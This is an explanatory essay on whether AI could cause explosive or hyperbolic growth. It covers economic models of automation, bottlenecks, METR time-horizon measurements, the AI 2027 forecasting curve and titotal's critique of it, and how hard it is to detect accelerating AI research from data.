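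MacAskill and Moorhouse expect robots to remove the bottleneck in physical work. A humanoid robot costs about $100,000. If it could do a job that pays $50,000 a year, and worked five times as many hours as a person, it would do $250,000 worth of work a year. After $25,000 in running costs, it would pay for itself in less than six months. Owners could then spend the earnings on more robots. The calculation assumes a robot as capable as the worker, but MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the dexterity of today's general-purpose robots to that of "an extremely drunk person". It also assumes that the price of the work stays the same, which can't last once very many robots do the same job.

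If AI and robots could replace people throughout the economy, investment could produce workers as well as machines. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, show how this would add a second feedback to the weak one from new ideas. They cite an estimate of 0.32 for the returns ratio of the American economy, almost the same as MacAskill and Moorhouse's 0.31. With that ratio, even if doubling all the machines and AI workers multiplied output by only 1.6 without any new ideas, the extra output would pay for almost exactly enough new ideas to make growth hyperbolic.

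Erdil and Besiroglu complained in 2023 that many people who cite bottlenecks never calculate how much growth the bottlenecks would allow. The complaint was fair then, but Jones and Tonetti have since done such calculations. Erdil and Besiroglu also summarize standard models as predicting explosive growth when AI can replace people in "a majority or all" tasks, but in the weak-link models, a majority is not enough if σ is well below 1.

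Substitution might still be easier than Jones and Tonetti assume. They describe the economy as a fixed list of tasks, which new technology finds new ways to do. But when one task becomes expensive, companies can redesign a product to need less of it, and customers can buy something else. Better simulations could also replace some experiments. The evidence so far mostly favours low values of σ, though none of it comes from an economy in which machines could do almost any job. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for substitution between capital and labour, and in Nordhaus's data consumers generally did not shift their spending towards goods that became cheaper. Information equipment was an exception, as its share of spending rose while its price collapsed.

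### Clinical trials, experiments and construction

Some steps take a minimum amount of time, however much thinking goes into them. During the COVID pandemic, the US Food and Drug Administration had to announce meetings of its vaccine advisers at least 15 days ahead. It held the meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their trial results. A government can shorten a notice period, but a trial that checks whether patients are healthy after five years takes at least five years.

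Suppose a drug takes ten years from the first idea to approval, six of them in trials. Infinitely fast thinking would cut the ten years to six. With enough patients and clinics, companies could also test a hundred times as many drugs at once, so the number of new drugs each year could still rise enormously after the initial delay. The six-year minimum limits progress more when each trial has to build on the results of the last. Only one six-year trial fits into a decade, so fitting a century of learning from trials into that decade would mean getting it all from a single round.

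MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that the pace of technology as a whole is an average over many fields. Even with no progress in medicine, enough progress in mathematics, computer science and other fields could add up to a century's worth. This is a reasonable way to count inventions, but it is less helpful for predicting output, because in a weak-link economy the slowest essential tasks matter much more than the average.

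Construction also takes time, but it limits growth less than it might seem to. New power plants and high-tech factories take about one to three years to build, though Tesla finished its Shanghai factory in ten months. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine automated factories that can each build another factory in two years. If three-quarters of them do this while the rest make other goods, the number of factories grows by 75% every two years, or 32% a year. A two-year building time rules out doublings every week, but it allows growth about ten times as fast as today's. Erdil and Besiroglu likewise find that investment delays of a few years reduce growth only slightly.

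Growth could be faster still if construction times fell. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that fruit flies, which have brains, digestion and limbs, can double their total mass in less than a week. This shows that complex machinery can copy itself quickly. But the flies grow from food that other organisms have made, whereas factories would also need mines, refineries and power stations.

### How fast is explosive?

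The two sides set different thresholds, and they don't all measure the same thing.

| Source | What counts as explosive | When it might happen |
|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | Output grows by more than 20% a year, doubling in under four years | A century or more after 2014, on past trends |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | World output rises to 30% above its previous peak within a year | About even odds by 2100 |
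| Jones and Tonetti | Growth rises without limit until income becomes infinite | Shortly before 2060 in their faster simulation |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Technology advances by a century's worth in a decade | In the ten years beginning soon after AI matches human researchers |

A century of technological progress in a decade would not by itself meet any of the other three definitions. Technology would grow by 12.5% a year. Output would grow faster, since people would also build more machines, but its growth would settle at about 19% a year if workers still earned two-thirds of income. MacAskill and Moorhouse could therefore be right about technology while Nordhaus was right that no economic singularity was near.

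Output is also a poor guide to how much a technology changes the world. American farming became vastly more productive in the twentieth century, which is partly why it shrank to about 1% of the economy. Jones adds that weak links may make AI's dangers arrive sooner even as they delay its benefits, because damage to one essential link can disrupt everything that depends on it. An AI that was superhuman only at software engineering would add little to output, but someone could use it to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

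## What do current measurements show about the shape of AI progress?

An acceleration in AI would be slow to show up in economic output, so researchers look for it in tests of AI systems. But some measures of ability can go to infinity even when the systems' actual progress is finite.

### When infinity means no more mistakes

Engineers often rate a machine by its mean time between failures, the average time it runs before something goes wrong. Ord applies this measure to AI. Suppose a system gets 10% of its tasks wrong, and its failure rate falls by one percentage point a month:

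| Month | Tasks done correctly | Average number of tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 |
| 5 | 95% | 20 |
| 8 | 98% | 50 |
| 9 | 99% | 100 |
| 10 | 100% | Infinite |

The last column equals 100/(10 − t), where t is the number of months. This is hyperbolic growth with t* = 10, but in month 10 the system simply stops making mistakes. Ord calls such a case a coordinate singularity, after the spurious infinity at a black hole's event horizon. Few systems ever become perfectly reliable, but perfect reliability is not paradoxical, so this measure could reach a literal singularity without any great event.

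The best-known measure of general AI ability, METR's time horizon, behaves similarly. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a set of computer tasks and records how often AI systems complete the same tasks. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. A system with a two-hour horizon often finishes a two-hour task much sooner than a person would. The 80% horizon is shorter because it demands more reliability. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) reports that it is about a fifth as long in METR's data.

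If a system had the same chance of a fatal mistake in every hour of a task, its time horizon would be proportional to its mean time between failures, and its 50% horizon would be 3.1 times its 80% horizon. The actual ratio is about five, which means success falls off more gradually than this as tasks get longer, so the time horizon and the mean time between failures are related but not equivalent. Ord says only that the time horizon is "somewhat like" a mean time between failures.

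He concludes from the likeness that a system with an infinite horizon could do METR's kinds of task reliably at any length, but might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning. Another system might also do the same tasks with far less computing power. The horizon also measures only the length of tasks. A system that never made a mistake could still take three months to train its successor, whereas a singularity in the research loop requires generation times that shrink towards zero.

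Time horizons could accelerate without recursive self-improvement. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that on software tasks with easily checked results, an AI can keep noticing and repairing its own mistakes, so beyond some point each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last. For example, raising the share of mistakes an AI repairs from 90% to 95% halves the number that survive, which doubles the average time between them. The next doubling requires another 2.5 percentage points, and the one after that 1.25. If human engineers raised the repair rate steadily, each doubling would take half as long as the one before, and the time between surviving mistakes would become infinite when the rate reached 100%.

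### The curve behind AI 2027

Lifland and Jurkovic used a curve of this type in one of the forecasts behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025 in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. They predicted when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. Their simpler method extended METR's 80% horizon, which was 15 minutes in March 2025, to the length they thought a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic's central estimate of that length was 1.5 months of human work, and Lifland's was ten years.

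They gave a probability of 45 to 50% to exponential growth, with a central doubling time of 4.5 months, and 10% to something slower. The remaining 40 to 45% went to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before:

1. The doublings take 4.5 months, 4.05 months, 3.65 months and so on. The first n of them take 45 × (1 − 0.9^n) months.
2. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 45 months, ten times the length of the first. Counting from March 2025, the horizon becomes infinite around the end of 2028.
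3. Solving for the horizon after t months gives 15 minutes × (45/(45 − t))^6.58, which is hyperbolic growth with p = 6.58.

The table shows the results for other percentages. It leaves out the extra speed-up Lifland and Jurkovic expected from AI's help with research, which they modelled separately.

| Each doubling, compared with the one before | Horizon of 1.5 working months | Horizon of ten working years | Infinite horizon |
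|---|---|---|---|
| Equally long | 45 months | 73 months | Never |
| 5% shorter | 36 months | 51 months | 90 months |
| 10% shorter | 29 months | 37 months | 45 months |
| 15% shorter | 24 months | 28 months | 30 months |

The predicted date of an infinite horizon differs by five years between the second row and the last, but the predicted date of a 1.5-month horizon differs by only one year. A forecast of when a finite threshold will be reached can therefore be fairly robust even when the date of infinity is almost arbitrary, provided that the threshold is close enough.

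### titotal's critique

The curve's main critic is titotal, a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal first objects that Lifland and Jurkovic didn't explain why they chose 10% and used exactly that value in every simulation, although it is one of the most influential numbers in the model. The caption on a graph accompanying the scenario gave 15% instead. When titotal asked about the graph, Lifland confirmed that the model had not produced it, and later agreed that it did not represent the model well.

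A second objection is that the date when the horizon becomes infinite does not depend on how capable AI is at the start. The time until then is always the first doubling time divided by the percentage reduction. A Reddit user tested this by cutting the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The simulation's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, though its median moved to 2035. The table's 10% curve behaves similarly. Starting from 15 nanoseconds adds 36 doublings but delays a 1.5-month horizon by only about 15 months, because nearly all the extra doublings happen in quick succession at the end.

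Lifland answered that the chance of super-exponential growth should depend on the starting horizon, so someone who starts from nanoseconds should also lower that chance. In May 2025 he changed the model to make the chance start lower and rise as the horizon lengthens. This is a fair answer to the nanosecond test, but it doesn't justify choosing 10%.

He also made the percentage uncertain. The model needed this, as titotal had argued, but it delayed the median forecast by only about a month. The largest change, about 13 months, came from a better treatment of diminishing returns to research. Altogether, the median for the time-horizon method moved from August 2027 to February 2029.

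titotal found another problem by running the model backwards. In 2022, before AI tools had much effect on research, the model had research running well below its normal human speed. It therefore implied a much larger speed-up since then than the 3 to 30% that Jurkovic himself estimated. Lifland and Jurkovic have since reported an error in this part of the code. They had meant to let AI's contribution grow from a small base on top of the human speed, but the code made the whole speed grow instead. In their example, research halfway to a superhuman coder should have been 1.87 times as fast as without AI, and the code made it 3.06 times as fast. They estimate that this brought the median forward by about nine months. The intended formula also never falls below the human speed, so it removes the oddity that titotal found in 2022.

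### Is an infinite horizon absurd?

Lifland and Jurkovic gave some reasons to expect later doublings to be easier. Someone who can complete a one-month project probably needs few new skills for a two-month one, whereas going from one day to two may require more. They guessed that going from a week to a year might be about twice as easy as going from an hour to a week. Each of these ranges covers roughly six doublings, and 0.9^6 is 0.53, so the guess agrees with the 10% figure. titotal doubts their guess because AI systems learn from examples and there are far fewer worked examples of year-long projects than of short ones, but neither side offers a measurement.

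The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, has also argued that if some AI system will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, the trend "must shoot to infinity in finite time". A physicist who reads the group's blog quotes this reasoning and wants to call such trends unphysical. Similarly, titotal thinks it unreasonable for the horizon to shoot to infinity, since an infinite horizon literally means a task that would take a person forever.

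Ord's example shows that such a curve need not be unphysical, since an infinite horizon could simply mean that the success rate no longer falls below 80% as tasks get longer. But Lifland and Jurkovic had themselves pointed out a gap in the AI Futures Project's argument. METR measures how often a system succeeds, regardless of how often people do. People also fail more often on longer tasks, so an AI could beat them at every length and still have a finite horizon. The argument works only if the horizon measures AI against people. Even then, it would not show that the horizon follows this particular curve on its way to infinity.

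In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its AI 2027 timelines model. Its *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* calls the new version a significant restructuring and says that some of titotal's points were useful in developing it. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that improvements since April had made the median date for full automation of coding roughly three to five years later, mainly through better modelling of how AI speeds up research. A reader who tried the new model commented on titotal's critique that the number controlling how much easier each doubling gets is still crucial.

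### METR's measurements since 2025

Lifland and Jurkovic had two doubling times to choose between. In METR's first report, the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, but about every 3.5 months from 2024 onwards. METR (January 2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, repeated the analysis with a revised set of tasks:

| Period | Doubling time of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Since 2019 | About 196 days |
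| Since 2023 | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 89 days |

A super-exponential curve would produce doubling times that get shorter in more recent periods. A single change from one steady exponential to a faster one would too, because the longer periods would average the slow years with the fast ones. METR had suggested a possible cause for such a change, which is that companies had recently begun training models to carry out long tasks by themselves. This might be a one-time boost that fades when the easy gains are gone.

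Release dates can also make growth look faster than it is. titotal notes that companies seem to be releasing models sooner after finishing them. Suppose a company released one model seven months after finishing it, and another 24 months later, one month after finishing it. The models were finished 30 months apart. If the horizon doubled six times between them, the doubling time is four months measured by release dates, but five months measured by when the models were finished.

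Corrections to the measurements can be as large as the effect researchers are looking for. In METR's January table, the 50% horizon was 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later. That is one doubling every 3.7 months. Two months after the table was published, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, March 2026) described a correction that lowered recent models' values by up to 20%. If the newer model lost the full 20% and the older one nothing, the doubling time would be 4.3 months. For comparison, the first doubling on Lifland and Jurkovic's curve takes 4.5 months and the third takes 3.6.

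A further obstacle is the length of the tasks. The longest ones in METR's set take people about 16 hours, and METR warns that it can't reliably measure horizons beyond that. By May 2026, METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was "at least" 16 hours. This is a serious handicap for anyone trying to identify the curve:

1. A 50% horizon of 16 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of about 3.2 hours, using the ratio of five.
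2. Growing from 15 minutes to 3.2 hours takes about 3.7 doublings.
3. With steady doublings of 4.5 months, this takes 16.6 months. With each doubling 10% shorter, it takes 14.5 months.

Within the range that METR can measure, a curve that becomes infinite in 2028 and one that never does are only two months apart. After ten doublings they would be about 16 months apart, but measuring that gap would require tasks that take people weeks or months.

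In METR's measurements, the horizon grew from 60 minutes to at least 16 hours in little more than a year. That is four doublings, at roughly three to four months each, which is at least as fast as the central curve in *AI 2027*. But a steady doubling time of three and a half months would explain this growth as well as a shrinking one would.

### Two curves through the same points

titotal gives a good demonstration of how little the early data could reveal. The METR data available in 2025 covered only 11 models. He fitted two curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers. One was Lifland and Jurkovic's type of curve, with a first doubling of 4.6 months and each later doubling 8.4% shorter. The other has the square of time in its exponent, like Ord's example of an AI measure that grows by 10%, 20% and then 30% a month. Both are super-exponential, and both fit the data about equally well.

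By 2030, the time horizon is infinite on the first curve and a few months on the second. More careful fitting could not have shown which curve is right, because they separate only after the data end. For this reason, titotal agrees with METR's decision not to fit anything more complicated than an exponential to so few points. That is sensible when reporting data, but it doesn't make the exponential more likely to be true.

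Data from more models would help in choosing between these two curves, but no finite record can settle Ord's convergence test, because the test depends on returns at every level. Ord adds that in borderline cases, tiny differences in returns determine whether growth reaches infinity or never does, while measurements of intelligence are rough and noisy.

### How much research do AI systems already do?

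Researchers could also try to observe the feedback loop itself, rather than test finished models. AI companies have begun to publish figures on their own use of AI. Li and colleagues describe a September 2026 report in which OpenAI said that by mid-August its research organisation was running coding agents for 3.1 workdays per human workday. Its researchers were also running more experiments and giving the agents more complex tasks.

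Nobody has shown that an agent workday is worth as much as a human one, so we can't conclude that OpenAI's research workforce had roughly quadrupled. An agent may do work that no researcher would have thought worth doing, or make mistakes that a person then has to find. If the two kinds of workday were equal, there would be 4.1 times as much research labour. In the standard model of research, this would make progress 7.2 times as fast with λ = 1.40 but only 1.5 times as fast with λ = 0.3.

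Li and colleagues stress that the figure does not estimate research labour or the returns ratio r. Estimating r requires both the growth in effective research effort and the resulting improvement in software, and agent runtime measures neither. Computing power was also growing during the same period, which makes it hard to tell how much of any extra progress came from the agents, and people were still directing the work.

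### How many improvements would an ideal observer need?

Better records would still leave a statistical problem, because discoveries arrive at irregular intervals. A run of quick successes can look like acceleration, and a few slow months can hide it. Li and colleagues calculate how much evidence an observer would need under almost ideal conditions. The observer sees every improvement to the software and the exact time it arrives, and has to decide between two possibilities:

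- Improvements arrive at a constant average rate, and each multiplies the quality of the software by the same factor. This is exponential growth.
- Each improvement also raises the average rate of arrival by a fixed percentage. This is growth towards a literal singularity.

The observer even knows the starting rate and the size of the percentage in advance. The only unknown is which of the two processes is happening. The next table uses the numbers from Li and colleagues' earlier illustration to show how many improvements are needed to keep the chance of error in either direction at or below 5%.

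| Effect of each improvement on quality | Improvements needed | Average time this takes | Quality by then, relative to the start | Average time left before infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 3.6 times | 10.1 months |
| Adds 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 17 times | 5.6 months |
| Doubles it | 9 | 17.3 months | 512 times | 1.7 months |
| Multiplies it by ten | 5 | 24.9 months | 100,000 times | 0.3 months |

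An observer can recognise the acceleration while most of the expected time still remains if progress consists of many small steps, because the luck averages out. With a few large leaps, the observer becomes certain too late for it to be of much use. If each improvement doubles the quality, the observer has to wait until improvements are arriving 11 times as fast as at the start.

When the acceleration is weak, the number of improvements the observer needs is roughly proportional to 1/ℓ^(2/3), where ℓ is the amount each improvement adds to the logarithm of the arrival rate. After k improvements, that logarithm has risen by kℓ, and the next waiting time provides evidence in proportion to k²ℓ². The total evidence from n waiting times is therefore roughly proportional to n³ℓ². The observer needs a fixed total, so n must grow as ℓ shrinks. If each improvement adds only an eighth as much acceleration,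 the observer needs about four times as many improvements.

Real observers are in a worse position, partly because they don't know the starting rate. Li and colleagues suggest, but haven't proved, that this uncertainty alone would require about 1.6 times as many improvements when the acceleration is weak. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of improvements would be enough to detect it reliably. The calculation also assumes that the acceleration was present from the start of the record and that the observer decides only once. Someone who checks after every improvement has more chances to raise a false alarm.

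It is also unclear what counts as one improvement. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by one of its internal AI models. Li and colleagues note that these formed 372 families of related results. Computers could check the proofs in many of them, but not all, and a day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Depending on the counting rule, an observer could count 722, 719 or 372 discoveries, or wait until mathematicians had decided how many were important. The same difficulty would arise with improvements to AI software, most of which companies don't publish. However, a real observer might have useful information that the model leaves out, such as internal plans or the results of individual experiments.

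Even an observer who correctly concludes that progress is accelerating, and who knows every number in the model, would find the date of infinity hard to predict. When each improvement doubles the quality, the average time left until that date is always 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, with a 90% range from 2.1 to 7.1 times. The range therefore narrows only in proportion to the average time left, from about 22 months wide at the illustration's starting pace of one doubling every 4.5 months to about 5 months wide when doublings take a month.

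Li and colleagues calculate that if a safety measure takes a year to put in place, work on it must begin while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months to have a 95% chance of being ready before their model reaches infinity. Their illustration starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months, so in that model it would already be too late to have a 95% chance.

Passing the test also would not establish that progress was heading for infinity. Both of the observer's options assume that improvements start contributing to research immediately. A short fixed delay would keep progress finite, but the early acceleration would look almost the same, so the observer could not tell whether there was a delay.

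Ord therefore recommends measuring the generation time directly, and suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report it. He particularly wants figures for a model's initial training and for the later stage in which it learns by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers. These figures could not confirm an approaching singularity either, since a generation time that has fallen for years can still stop falling. But they would show how much of an acceleration came from faster rounds and how much from larger gains per round, which time horizons and counts of agent workdays cannot show.
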